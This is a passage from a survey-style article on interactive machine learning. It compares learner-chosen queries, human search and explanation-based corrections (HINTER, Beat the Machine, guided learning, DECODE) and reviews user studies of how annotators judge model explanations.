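The teacher in that test was a program, which can easily check thousands of predictions after each round. Dasgupta and colleagues say that the procedure is better for teaching machines than humans. Popordanoska and colleagues therefore have the teacher compare rules instead. Let $h^*$ be the correct classifier and $g^*$ its summary as rules. Let $L$ be the share of instances on which two classifiers disagree, and let $\rho$ be the largest disagreement between any classifier the learner could produce and its own summary. Then

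$$L(h, h^*) \;\le\; L(h, g) + L(g, g^*) + L(g^*, h^*) \;\le\; \rho + 0 + \rho \;=\; 2\rho.$$

The middle term is zero because teaching continues until the learner's rules match $g^*$. If the rules always agreed with the classifier on at least 95% of instances, for example, the final classifier's error rate would be at most 10%. Simpler rules need fewer examples, because there are fewer possible rule lists to tell apart, but they usually have a larger $\rho$.

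The bound depends on strong assumptions. The learner must fit every example exactly and be able to represent the correct classifier. The teacher must notice every difference between the current rules and the ideal ones, which requires knowing the ideal rules in advance. The proof also uses labels from $g^*$, which may be wrong for some examples.

$\rho$ is a worst case over all possible classifiers. A support vector machine like the one above can reproduce almost any colouring of well-separated points, even a random one, while a short list of rules matches a random colouring only slightly more than half the time. In that case $\rho$ is close to 0.5, and the bound allows an error rate of almost 100%. In practice the rules matched the classifier much better, usually with an F1 score above 0.8 against its predictions.

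The limit on the number of examples can be just as loose. If there were 1,041 instances, a million possible rule lists, $t = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula would allow about 1,870 examples, more than the whole dataset contains. So the theory gives a reason to expect a faithful summary to help a very good teacher, but it doesn't predict what a person could achieve with 100 queries.

### Testing the method with simulated annotators

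The researchers tested HINTER, a version that takes its rules from a decision tree, on the red and blue points and on 15 public datasets with between 150 and 48,842 instances. They made a second version of each public dataset with artificial unknown unknowns by dividing the instances into 100 clusters and reversing the labels in ten of them. They gave each altered instance a weight of 25 to make mistakes in those clusters count more. Each run began with five labelled instances and added one in each of 100 rounds.

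A program took the place of the annotator. It chose a rule, then returned a random instance that the classifier got wrong among those the rule covered. The probability of choosing rule $i$ was

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\theta m_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta m_j}},$$

where $m_i$ is 1 minus the rule's F1 score and $\theta$ represents the annotator's attention. Suppose there are two rules, with F1 scores of 0.5 and 0.6. With $\theta = 100$, which the researchers used in most experiments, the program almost always chooses the worse rule. With $\theta = 10$ it chooses the worse rule 73% of the time, and with $\theta = 1$ only 52% of the time, almost at random.

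They compared HINTER with uncertainty sampling, a version of uncertainty sampling that also favours typical instances, and guided learning, in which people search for examples of a requested class. They simulated guided learning by drawing equal numbers of random instances from both classes. The table shows F1 scores averaged over all rounds, with each public dataset weighted equally.

| Data | Uncertainty | Uncertainty and typicality | Guided learning | HINTER |
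|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue points | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 15 public datasets | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| The same, with altered clusters | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

On the red and blue points, HINTER beat the better of the two active learners by 15 percentage points. It found most of the clusters. Guided learning did worst because it asked for too many red points and too few blue ones, so the classifier extended the red areas too far.

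This lead does not carry over to the other data. Including the red and blue points, HINTER was best or tied for best on 9 of the 16 original datasets and on 7 of the 15 with altered clusters. On average it did no better than plain uncertainty sampling in either group. Its largest shortfalls were 8 points, on the speech dataset phoneme and on the altered version of banknote, a forgery-detection dataset. Popordanoska and colleagues name a few datasets on which HINTER did poorly, but they also write that it "performs similarly or outperforms all competitors" on all the datasets, which these figures don't support. HINTER should have had its biggest advantage on the altered datasets, because the researchers designed them to contain the kind of mistake that active learning misses.

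Making the simulated annotator less attentive did little harm to F1. With $\theta = 10$, F1 stayed close to the level for the most attentive annotator. With $\theta = 1$, it fell only slightly on the red and blue points and on banknote, and it rose on a dataset of German credit applications. The researchers take this as evidence that the method works even with inattentive people. But $\theta$ affects only which rule the program picks. Even the least attentive simulated annotator labels every instance correctly, never mistakes a correct prediction for an error, and always finds an error if one exists.

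The result also makes it less clear how much the rules contribute. If choosing rules almost at random works nearly as well as choosing the worst one, HINTER's lead on the red and blue points may come mainly from receiving a real mistake in almost every round. The experiments don't test this with an annotator who supplies random mistakes without seeing any rules.

### Why the low narrative bias was almost guaranteed

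HINTER had the lowest narrative bias on every dataset, which the researchers present as evidence that it protects people from overestimating the model. The simulation makes this result nearly inevitable. If the classifier gets every query wrong, its F1 score on the queries is 0, so the narrative bias is 0 minus the F1 score on the test set. On a dataset of Australian credit applications, for example, HINTER's F1 was 0.83 and its narrative bias was −0.83. Apart from the minus sign, the two figures match on 18 of the 31 datasets and differ by only 0.01 on two more.

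By this measure, a model that is accurate on the test set gets a better bias score than an inaccurate one if the annotator shows it only mistakes. The researchers point out that HINTER's users would see the full list of rules as well as the queries, so a low value means that the rules are useful for finding bad mistakes. But in the simulation, the program found the mistakes by checking the correct labels, which a person wouldn't have.

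A strongly negative bias also misrepresents the model by making it look much worse than it is. A bias of 0 gives the most accurate impression, and guided learning came closest to 0 on 14 of the 16 original datasets.

The results for active learning are more informative, since its queries could be right or wrong. The clearest support for the researchers' argument comes from the red and blue points, where uncertainty sampling had a narrative bias of 0.34, so its queries made a poor classifier look much better than it was. On the original public datasets, though, both active learners had a negative bias in 12 of 15 cases. Their queries made the model look worse than it was, probably because the instances a model is unsure about are harder than average. Active learning therefore seems to make a model look better than it is only when the model has serious unknown unknowns.

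On the altered datasets, both active learners had a positive bias every time, but the size of the bias is hard to interpret. F1 scores lie between 0 and 1, so two of them can't differ by more than 1. Yet 42 of the 60 bias values for these datasets are above 1, and the highest is 17.89. The calculation may have included the weight of 25 on the altered instances, but the paper doesn't explain the figures.

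No people took part in these experiments, so the results can't show whether people would find the mistakes or whether flattering queries would lead them to trust a poor model. People have tried similar tasks in other studies. In *Contradict the Machine*, for example, Vandenhof and Law asked crowd workers to come up with instances that contradicted a rule. The simulated annotators also supplied only labelled instances and never corrected the model's reasons. The experiments therefore test how well a learner recovers from confident mistakes, but provide little evidence about shortcuts.

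### Alternating between machine and human choice

Reading a list of rules after every query takes effort, and distilling the classifier takes computation. Popordanoska and colleagues argue that both are worthwhile where overestimating a bad model would have serious consequences. They suggest limiting the rules to the regions where mistakes matter most, or starting with coarse rules and letting the person ask for more detail in suspicious areas.

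They also propose alternating between the two methods. The learner would normally choose the queries, and the person would take over at regular intervals, on request, or when the learner's queries no longer had much effect on the model. They left this for future research.

The last of these triggers is the least reliable, because new labels stop changing a model both when it has learned the task and when it has learned only the areas around the red clusters it knows. The learner can't use its own queries to tell which has happened. Switching at regular intervals avoids this problem, but it sometimes takes up the person's time when there is nothing to find.

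*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) had already made a theoretical case for combining the two. Its example is a line from 0 to 1 on which the points in one unknown interval are red. A learner that can only ask for labels may have to try about $1/\varepsilon$ points to learn the interval with an error of $\varepsilon$, because it has to land in the interval by luck. If a person supplies a single red point, the learner can find each end by repeatedly halving the remaining distance, which takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 7 queries for each end, or 14 in total, instead of about 100.

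Their algorithm, LARCH, extends this to several intervals, which resemble the red clusters in one dimension. It starts with a classifier that labels everything blue, and the person searches for an example that this classifier gets wrong. LARCH then allows more complicated classifiers that can fit the example and narrows them down with ordinary label queries. Next, the person searches for an example that every remaining classifier gets wrong. For 25 intervals and an error of 0.01, LARCH needs at most 31 searches. The rest of the work is done with label queries, which usually take less effort.

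This guarantee relies on a very capable person. They must find an example that every classifier still under consideration gets wrong, not just the current one, and they must report that no such example exists only when that is true. Someone who searches for an hour and finds nothing may have missed one, and LARCH could then stop too early.

No one seems to have directly tested the alternating scheme with explanations yet. In their 2023 overview, Teso and colleagues repeat the warning that local explanations can give a "deceptively optimistic" picture of a model if they don't cover its full range of behaviour. Some later work tries to improve the learner's own choices instead, such as Younesian and colleagues' rule of querying the most concentrated explanations.

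*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later study with people, and was partly motivated by the concern about narrative bias. Its two experiments, with 713 people in total, varied whether a supposed image classifier made most of its errors early or late. The order had little effect on the quality of people's corrections and none on how they rated the classifier. But all participants saw many errors, so the study doesn't show how people judge a model whose worst errors never appear among its queries.

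## Machine-chosen and human-chosen targets compared

The HINTER experiments involved no people, but other studies have compared real people, or search terms that people wrote, with rules that let the learner choose. Which works better depends on how rare the target is, how far training has progressed, what the person knows and whether the model is confident about its mistake. Most of these studies counted wrong labels rather than wrong reasons.

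### Finding ordinary mistakes

In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (2014), Groce, Kulesza and colleagues studied people who have to decide how far to trust a classifier that sorts their own messages. Only the user knows where a message belongs, and few users will check more than a few dozen. The researchers therefore looked for rules for choosing a small set of messages that includes as many of the classifier's mistakes as possible. Unlike active learning, which aims to improve the classifier, this kind of testing aims to show the user where it fails.

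They proposed three rules for choosing what to check:

- Lowest confidence picks the messages whose predicted label has the lowest probability, much as uncertainty sampling does.
- Distance from the training data picks the messages that least resemble those in the training set.
- Least relevant picks the messages that contain the fewest of the 20 words most useful for telling the classes apart.

The distance rule represents each message as a list of numbers that records its words. It scores a message $x$ by its average cosine distance from the messages $t$ in the training set $L$:

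$$d(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t \in L}\left(1 - \frac{x \cdot t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}\right)$$

Each term is 0 if the two messages use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no words in common.

Groce and colleagues compared these rules with random choice and with two rules that imitate what people might do unaided. One picks the most typical messages of each class, and the other picks messages with many of the 20 useful words. They used newsgroup posts, Reuters news items and one Enron employee's emails, and trained two types of classifier on each. Each rule selected 5 to 25 messages, and they scored it by the share of those messages that the classifier had labelled wrongly.

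All three proposed rules beat random choice in all six combinations of data and classifier. The lowest-confidence rule did best in five of them and the distance rule in the sixth. With the best rules, 80% of the chosen messages exposed a mistake even when the classifier was 80% accurate, and these rules exposed at least three times as many mistakes as random choice. One classifier trained on the Reuters items misclassified only 3.5% of messages overall but 63% of those chosen by lowest confidence.

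The two methods that imitated human choice usually did no better than random choice, and sometimes did worse. Even a poor classifier tends to get typical messages right, so people who check the obvious examples can overestimate the model.

The researchers then tested 48 people, none of them computer science majors. Each person used four versions of a program, with ten minutes and 200 newsgroup messages per version. The classifier was 85% accurate, so each version had about 30 mistakes to find. Three versions highlighted messages according to one of the rules, and in the fourth, people chose for themselves what to test.

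| What the program highlighted | Average number of mistakes found |
|---|---|
| Messages with the lowest confidence | 12.2 |
| Messages far from the training data | 10.3 |
| Messages with the fewest relevant words | 10.0 |
| Nothing | 6.5 |

People found nearly twice as many mistakes with the best rule as unaided. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendations, because the three versions that highlighted recommended messages also copied each of the user's verdicts to very similar messages with the same predicted label, which left fewer messages to check. People could also ignore the highlighting and check any message.

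The advantage was smaller than in the automated experiments. With highlighting, people made about 55 checks in ten minutes, and about 20% of them exposed a mistake, compared with 15% of random checks. One reason is that the mistakes run out, since even a perfect ranking could put only 30 among the first 55 messages, whereas the automated experiments stopped at 25.

### Finding confident mistakes

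Groce and colleagues counted confident mistakes, which they call surprise failures, at several confidence thresholds, starting at 0.5. As expected, the lowest-confidence rule became useless as the threshold rose. The distance rule found significantly more surprise failures than random choice in three of the six combinations, at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The least-relevant rule did so in two, at some thresholds. A machine can therefore find some confident mistakes if its rule doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

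One message in the user study shows how much the rule can matter. It was a request for information about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship and belonged under religion, but the classifier confidently put it under computers. The message contained none of the 20 useful words, so the least-relevant rule gave it top priority, and 19 of 23 people found the mistake. With the distance rule, 11 of 25 people found it, as did 9 of 24 with the lowest-confidence rule. This is only one message, and the researchers say surprise failures were too rare in the study for a statistical test.

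In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people for finding pages that a classifier got wrong with high confidence. The classifiers flagged web pages with hate speech or adult content so that advertisers could avoid them. Less than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, so a classifier that is right about 95% of pages in each class would miss hate speech on only about one page in 20,000. Someone checking pages at random would find about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged for every page of hate speech the classifier missed.

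Online workers submitted web addresses and received up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence, and trusted judges checked the true label. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers then created separate tasks for finding harmless pages that the classifier flagged and harmful pages that it missed.

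They compared the submissions with a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each level of confidence. They measured success as the share of pages the classifier got wrong.

| Classifier | Random sample across confidence levels | Pages chosen by workers |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

A quarter of the mistakes that workers found were pages the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most mistakes in the random sample were close calls. The mistakes the workers found also shared patterns, since a new model could learn to separate the two kinds of mistake among them. That model did poorly on the mistakes from the random sample, and a model trained on the random sample's mistakes did poorly on the workers'. The workers had apparently found groups of similar pages that the classifier misjudged, rather than isolated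 errors.

The percentages somewhat overstate how well the workers did. The system showed them the classifier's answer before they submitted a page, so they could drop pages that it got right, and the table leaves out those failed attempts. Attenberg and colleagues don't report how long the searches took or compare the workers with active learning. They point out that sampling only low-confidence pages would have exposed more mistakes than their random sample did, but none of the mistakes the classifier made with high confidence.

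Workers can also start from rules and try to contradict them. In Vandenhof and Law's *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019), the rules approximate only the model's confident predictions.

### When one class is rare

*Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) compares active learning with guided learning, in which people search for examples of each class. Its case also comes from advertising, where between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million may belong to an objectionable category. A learner can't easily choose examples of a class it has hardly seen.

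The researchers tested the methods on six collections of text in which the common class outnumbered the rare one by between 20 and 200 to 1. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random example of the rare class above a random example of the common one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC rose much faster with guided learning than with uncertainty sampling or a committee method designed for rare classes. The researchers then removed examples of the rare class from one collection. At 10,000 to 1, neither random nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find a single rare example in 10,000 labels.

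On newsgroup posts, where the rare class was science, uncertainty sampling improved quickly at first and then stalled. Attenberg and Provost followed each science post through training to find out why. The model kept confidently assigning some groups of science posts to the other class, so uncertainty sampling reached them only after it had used up the less certain posts. These groups were unknown unknowns, like the undiscovered red clusters.

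A search usually costs more than a label. On the newsgroup posts, guided learning and uncertainty sampling gave equal value when a search cost about eight times as much as a label. In the researchers' experience, online workers could find several hundred pages of a rare class at about twice the price of labelling, far below that break-even point. The price would probably rise as the easy examples ran out.

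In these experiments, a program rather than a person searched for examples. It drew equal numbers at random from the two classes, which requires knowing all the labels. A person with a search engine finds the kinds of examples that come to mind, and may never think of the unusual ones.

In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) used more realistic searches. A program simulated the user, but its search terms came from five Amazon data scientists who knew the data. The classifiers had to recognise four properties of customer reviews, such as whether the product was a book. Training started with no labels and added ten at a time until there were 200. In the main version, the program searched only until it had labelled two positive examples, then random or uncertainty sampling chose the remaining examples. The table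 gives average F1 scores over 100 runs.

| Property (share of reviews that have it) | Random | Random, after search | Uncertainty | Uncertainty, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified purchase (78%) | 0.881 | 0.882 | 0.889 | 0.888 |
| Five stars (62%) | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| Book (25%) | 0.829 | 0.840 | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| Film or television (6%) | 0.258 | 0.344 | 0.667 | 0.717 |

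Search made a clear difference only for film and television reviews. A random set of 200 reviews contains about 13 of these, and uncertainty sampling needs a trained classifier before it can start. For the other properties, random sampling soon supplied enough examples of both classes.

Search was not a substitute for the learner's choices, even for film and television. In another version, the program kept searching whenever fewer than a quarter of the labelled reviews were positive, and chose at random otherwise. This raised the F1 score to about 0.60, still below the 0.667 that uncertainty sampling reached without search. Attenberg and Provost had found a large advantage for guided learning at a similar imbalance, with adult content on about one page in 21. The difference may come from the classifiers. Levonian and colleagues built theirs on RoBERTa, a language model that already represents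 similar texts in similar ways, so a few positive examples may have been enough for uncertainty sampling to find more. The two studies also measured success differently.

Levonian and colleagues also tried the earlier study's idealised search, which returns equal numbers of examples from both classes. With random sampling, it improved the film and television score by 0.067, while the data scientists' terms improved it by 0.087. The idealised search therefore doesn't seem to have exaggerated the value of real search, at least for getting a classifier started.

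### When to hand the choice back to the learner

Both studies suggest starting with search and then switching to active learning. Attenberg and Provost tested a rule for when to switch. Their program estimated the model's accuracy $A$ after each round of searching and compared it with the total cost $c$ so far. It switched to uncertainty sampling once

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial c} \le t,$$

which means that an extra unit of cost was bringing no more than a chosen gain $t$. They tested this on the newsgroup posts with each search costing as much as eight labels, the price at which the two methods had tied. The combination reached an AUC in the high 0.90s at a much lower cost than either method alone. Search had supplied examples of the rare class, and uncertainty sampling then refined the boundary.

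In the Amazon study, the first few searches brought nearly all the benefit. With uncertainty sampling, searching for film and television reviews whenever positive labels were scarce raised the score only 0.002 above what the initial search achieved. Searching before a random fifth of the batches instead gave a score 0.012 lower.

Such a switching rule needs a fair estimate of the model's accuracy, and both search and active learning distort that estimate. Levonian and colleagues compared the F1 score estimated from the labelled reviews with the score on 10,000 other reviews. After 200 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling, the estimate was more than 0.1 too low for three of the four properties. The estimate for film and television was too high throughout. Popordanoska and colleagues found a similar pattern in narrative bias.

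Searching made the early estimates for books and for film and television too optimistic. Levonian and colleagues reduced the bias from uncertainty sampling by choosing two of every ten reviews at random and basing the estimate only on those. The estimates then varied more, because they relied on fewer reviews.

### What the person needs to know

People can search only for what they can name, and two of the data scientists' terms for film and television, "rotten tomatoes" and "cinema", returned no positive reviews. In the study by Groce and colleagues, people found mistakes hardest to spot in short messages that required specialist knowledge, like the one about Mission Aviation Fellowship. Highlighting such a message helps only if the reader can tell that the label is wrong.

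Slice discovery groups similar instances on which a model makes many errors, so people don't have to find these groups themselves, but they still have to interpret them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people interpret such groups correctly. They trained a network to detect objects in photographs and used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to group photographs in which it often missed an object. For comparison, they made sets of randomly chosen misses. Fifteen computer science students looked at 20 photographs from each of 12 groups and described the kind of photograph on which they thought the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

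The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
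| Random misses | 35% |

People learned more from Domino's groups than from random misses, and this was the only statistically significant difference. Even with Domino's groups, more than a quarter of their conclusions were wrong.

Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Descriptions of the algorithms' groups that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of those groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithms look for errors. If a network misses a few of many snowy stop signs, an algorithm may collect just those misses, and the viewer concludes that snow is the problem. Three people described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups. The researchers recommend also showing people examples that could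 contradict their first idea.

Rules are easier to check than a set of photographs, because they state what the instances have in common. But experts find it hard to write enough good rules from scratch. *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) describes a system, INTERVAL, that proposes rules for them. It first selects a text that the model is uncertain about for an expert to label. It then looks for patterns in that text that also occur in many unlabelled texts, and turns them into candidate rules for the same label.

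Some of the patterns come from a language model. For a restaurant review, INTERVAL adds the words "Overall, the experience is" and has the language model supply the next word. If the word is "terrible", a candidate rule is that any review that gets the same word is negative. One rule can therefore cover two reviews that share no phrase. The expert accepts or rejects the rule, and an accepted rule labels many texts at once.

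On six text classification tasks, INTERVAL needed as few as 10 queries to reach F1 scores that existing active learning methods couldn't match with 100. Combining rules with individual labels was worthwhile even when judging a rule took up to nine times as much effort as labelling a text. The machine chose the targets in both INTERVAL and the existing methods, so the gain came from asking the expert about something more general than a single text. Karamanolakis and colleagues also found that, among rules written by experts, precise ones produced better models than those that covered more texts less reliably. This suggests that experts should reject a doubtful rule even if it covers many texts.

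### Sharing the choice

Visual interactive labelling lets both the person and the learner choose which instances to label. The person sees the instances in a display, often with the learner's suggestions marked, and can follow the suggestions or pick other instances. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to evidence that people's own choices can match or beat active learning, especially early in labelling. In one system it describes, the learner proposes labels for instances it is confident about and directs the person to the uncertain ones.

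Many systems still leave the labelling order entirely to the user. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026) found active learning in only about eight of the papers it reviewed, and recommends that labelling systems suggest what to label next.

DECODE is a recent example of shared control in which users judge explanations instead of ordinary labels. The explanations are of features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a language model's internal activity into thousands of simpler parts. Other language models write a short explanation of each feature, and these are often wrong. The user compares an explanation with passages of text that activate the feature, then assigns the feature to one of five categories. One is for features with a good explanation, and the other four are for different faults in the feature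 or the explanation.

The system recommends features in three phases:

1. It starts with typical examples from different groups, because it has too few labels to judge its own uncertainty.
2. It then recommends the features about which its classifier is least certain.
3. Finally, it recommends features about which the classifier is confident but two other types of classifier disagree.

The last phase is meant to catch confident mistakes. The user decides when to move from one phase to the next, helped by a chart of how often the classifier's predictions change as labels accumulate. When the user is satisfied, the classifier labels the remaining features.

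Three experts used DECODE on 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b, a language model from Google. Each gave between 138 and 168 labels in about two hours. One of the researchers, helped by a language model, then labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had put in a final category. The table compares the results with those labels, using the average F1 score over the five categories.

| Source of the categories | F1 |
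|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds on automatic scores | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier labelling the rest | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Only the labels that an expert gave by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Only the labels that the classifier added | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts' own judgements were much better than the automatic ones, but the classifier extended them poorly to other features. Kim and colleagues think this is partly because the recommendations favoured ambiguous features, which are a poor basis for labelling the others. The combined experts had labelled every feature in the comparison by hand, so their score is weak evidence about the rest of the 16,384 features.

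Human judgement still corrected a serious fault in the automatic thresholds, which often missed features that respond to unrelated passages and have no coherent meaning. The thresholds identified only 10% of these features and classed most of the rest as well explained, while the experts' sessions identified 67% to 87%.

The study had no version in which the learner controlled the switching or the experts chose every feature themselves, so it can't show whether sharing the choice helped. The chart also has the same weakness as any rule that switches when new labels stop changing the model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that confident mistakes in regions without labels may go undetected in the last phase. One expert suggested also showing a random sample of the confident predictions, which would check them without relying on a classifier to assess them.

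A person's choice can also carry information of its own. If a teacher picks one photograph out of hundreds, a learner could infer that something about it matters. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes learners that compare the chosen example with others the teacher could have picked. But the benefit can disappear if real teachers don't choose the way the learner assumes they do.

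### Wrong labels and wrong reasons

None of these studies compares machine-chosen with human-chosen targets for explanation corrections. The closest evidence is Ribeiro and colleagues' comparison of SP-LIME with random selection, but participants in both groups were given posts rather than choosing them.

The results on wrong labels may not carry over to wrong reasons. The watermarked horse has the correct label, so "Beat the Machine" would pay almost nothing for the picture, and a user of the program by Groce and colleagues would mark it as right. The program might then copy that approval to other pictures with the same watermark.

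A rule that selects confident, correct predictions, like the one Satriani and colleagues tested, can show an annotator the watermarked horse even when nobody suspects a watermark, which gives it an advantage over human choice. Once the annotator has seen the watermark, human choice becomes more useful, because the annotator can search for other pictures that contain it.

Some evidence also suggests that reasons are worth collecting once someone has found a fault. Groce and colleagues' participants gave about 55 verdicts in ten minutes, and using these as training data raised the classifier's accuracy by 3%. In another study they cite, people spent ten minutes naming words and phrases that indicate a class. They entered only about 32, but accuracy rose by 5%. *Guided Feature Labeling for Budget-Sensitive Learning Under Extreme Class Imbalance* (Attenberg, Melville and Provost, 2010) likewise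 proposes using people's knowledge of features alongside labels when one class is very rare.

Researchers could compare machine-chosen and human-chosen targets directly by giving two groups of annotators the same amount of time to correct explanations. The learner would choose the instances for one group, and the other group would choose its own. The researchers would then test both corrected models on data without the shortcut.

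## How annotators respond, and what corrections cost

Most of the experiments above replaced the annotator with a program that recognises every wrong reason and corrects it perfectly. A person may overlook a wrong reason, defer to the model and accept it, or describe the fault in a way that training can't use. Corrections also take time that the person could spend on labels.

### Noticing that a reason is wrong

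Teso and Kersting gave their questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from an introductory course on deep learning. The students watched a machine learn to classify black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels, and they knew the correct rule, which was that an image is positive if its two top corners are white. They saw three sessions of five rounds each, all with the same images, predictions and labels. In each session, the first three predictions were wrong and the last two were right.

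The first session had no explanations. In the second, each explanation highlighted the two most relevant pixels, and from the fourth round these were the two top corners. In the third, the explanations never settled on the top corners. The table shows how many students answered "yes" to each question.

| Question | No explanations | Explanations reach the correct rule | Explanations do not |
|---|---|---|---|
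| Did the system learn to classify images correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check it on ten random images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

The students paid attention to the reasons. Without explanations, six of the 17 believed the system had learned the right rule. Eleven believed it when the explanations agreed with the rule, but only two did in the third session, when the explanations disagreed with it. The predictions were the same in all three sessions. Fewer students wanted to test the system further after the third session, which Teso and Kersting interpret as a sign that the students were confident in their distrust.

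This was an easy test, because the students knew the right rule and had only nine pixels to consider. Annotators usually don't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in partly synthetic data, so they knew what each model relied on. They assessed three types of explanation: weights on parts of the input, concepts, and rankings of training examples.

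All three were ineffective when the user didn't know the shortcut in advance, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heat map can highlight the background without showing that the model relies on the blur. Weights on parts of the input also sometimes indicated a shortcut that the model did not use, so an annotator who acted on them would be correcting a fault the model didn't have.

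People can also read too much into an explanation. An annotator might, for example, assume that the heat map for one horse picture shows how the model recognises all horses. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports interviews in which people drew conclusions that their explanation did not support. Giving them a more suitable explanation did not reliably change how they understood the first one.

### Agreeing with the model too easily

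In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) studied how explanations affect the labels people give. They asked 36 online workers to judge from census records whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. A logistic regression model chose each record by label entropy and retrained after every answer. Twelve workers saw only the record, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw both plus a bar chart of the five features that contributed most to the prediction.

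Each worker practised on 20 records, then answered 20 queries from a model that had just started learning and 20 from a model that had received 200 correct answers. Training used only the workers' labels, so the study tests whether explanations improve labels but not whether corrections improve a model.

Explanations didn't improve the models. With the early model, accuracy after 20 queries was 67.0% for workers who saw only records, 64.2% for those who also saw predictions and 64.0% for those who saw explanations as well. With the later model, it was between 80% and 81% for all three groups. None of the differences between groups was significant.

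The effect on individual workers depended on how well they knew the task, as measured by their practice scores. Seeing an explanation with the prediction, rather than the prediction alone, made more knowledgeable workers label more accurately. It made less knowledgeable workers less accurate and more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. Psychologists call this anchoring, where an answer that people see first pulls their own judgement towards it.

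Each group had only twelve people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. It still matters for explanation corrections, because an annotator who doesn't know the subject well may be persuaded by a shortcut that looks plausible. Ghai and colleagues suggest having people make their own judgement before they see the explanation, or showing an explanation that doesn't reveal the model's answer.

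*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) found a similar tendency to accept wrong answers among 18 machine learning experts, who made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept a classifier's identification of a bird. The classifier compares patches of the picture with patches of similar training pictures. Some participants saw only the matching patches. Others could also choose which patches the classifier should use and see how its answer changed.

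| Classifier's original answer | Matching patches only | Could also choose patches |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Wrong | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| All | 72.7% | 73.6% |

The table shows the share of correct decisions. Being able to guide the classifier made no significant difference, and both groups accepted about 40% of the wrong answers. A wrong answer that stays the same after a participant changes the patches can apparently give false reassurance. Participants rejected such answers only 53% of the time, compared with 65% when the change led to the correct species.

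Nguyen and colleagues point out that most of the birds were clearly visible and centred in the picture, so the classifier may have needed little guidance. They also didn't retrain it on the participants' choices. The result therefore doesn't contradict evidence that corrections can improve a model, but it shows that controlling the model's attention won't necessarily help people spot its mistakes.

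### What people want to correct

The workers who saw explanations in the census study also rated them. They gave higher ratings when the model's prediction was correct than when it was wrong, so the ratings contained some information, but much of it was already in the labels. Ghai and colleagues therefore looked separately at predictions the worker had rejected and those the worker had accepted.

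Among rejected predictions, ratings tended to be higher when the model had been right ($p = 0.10$), so a high rating could be a sign that the worker's label was wrong. Among accepted predictions, the ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also suggest that people may be less inclined to accept a prediction and criticise its explanation than to reject a prediction whose explanation they like. That would be a problem for CAIPI, which collects explanation corrections only when the annotator accepts the prediction.

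The workers left 258 written comments, of which 142 were specific enough to use. In the largest group, 81 comments, workers wanted a feature to count for more or less, as in "Too much weight put into being married". In another 28, they wanted the model to drop a feature, add one or reverse a feature's effect. The rest were about matters such as how features rank or combine.

CAIPI's corrections can only mark a feature as irrelevant, so at least 57% of these usable comments would not fit its format. When people asked for a change in weight, they typically mentioned just one feature, whereas the simulated annotators in most experiments mark everything that is wrong. Some people kept adjusting the same weight over several queries, which suggests annotators may prefer to correct a model gradually.

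*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested how people react to explanations they can't respond to. In two experiments, with 178 and 180 online workers, each person reviewed 20 emails that a classifier had sorted into "hockey" and "baseball". The classifier was 76.5% accurate in the first experiment and 94.4% in the second. Half the workers saw the three most influential words in each email. A third of all the workers could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named three words that the classifier should use.

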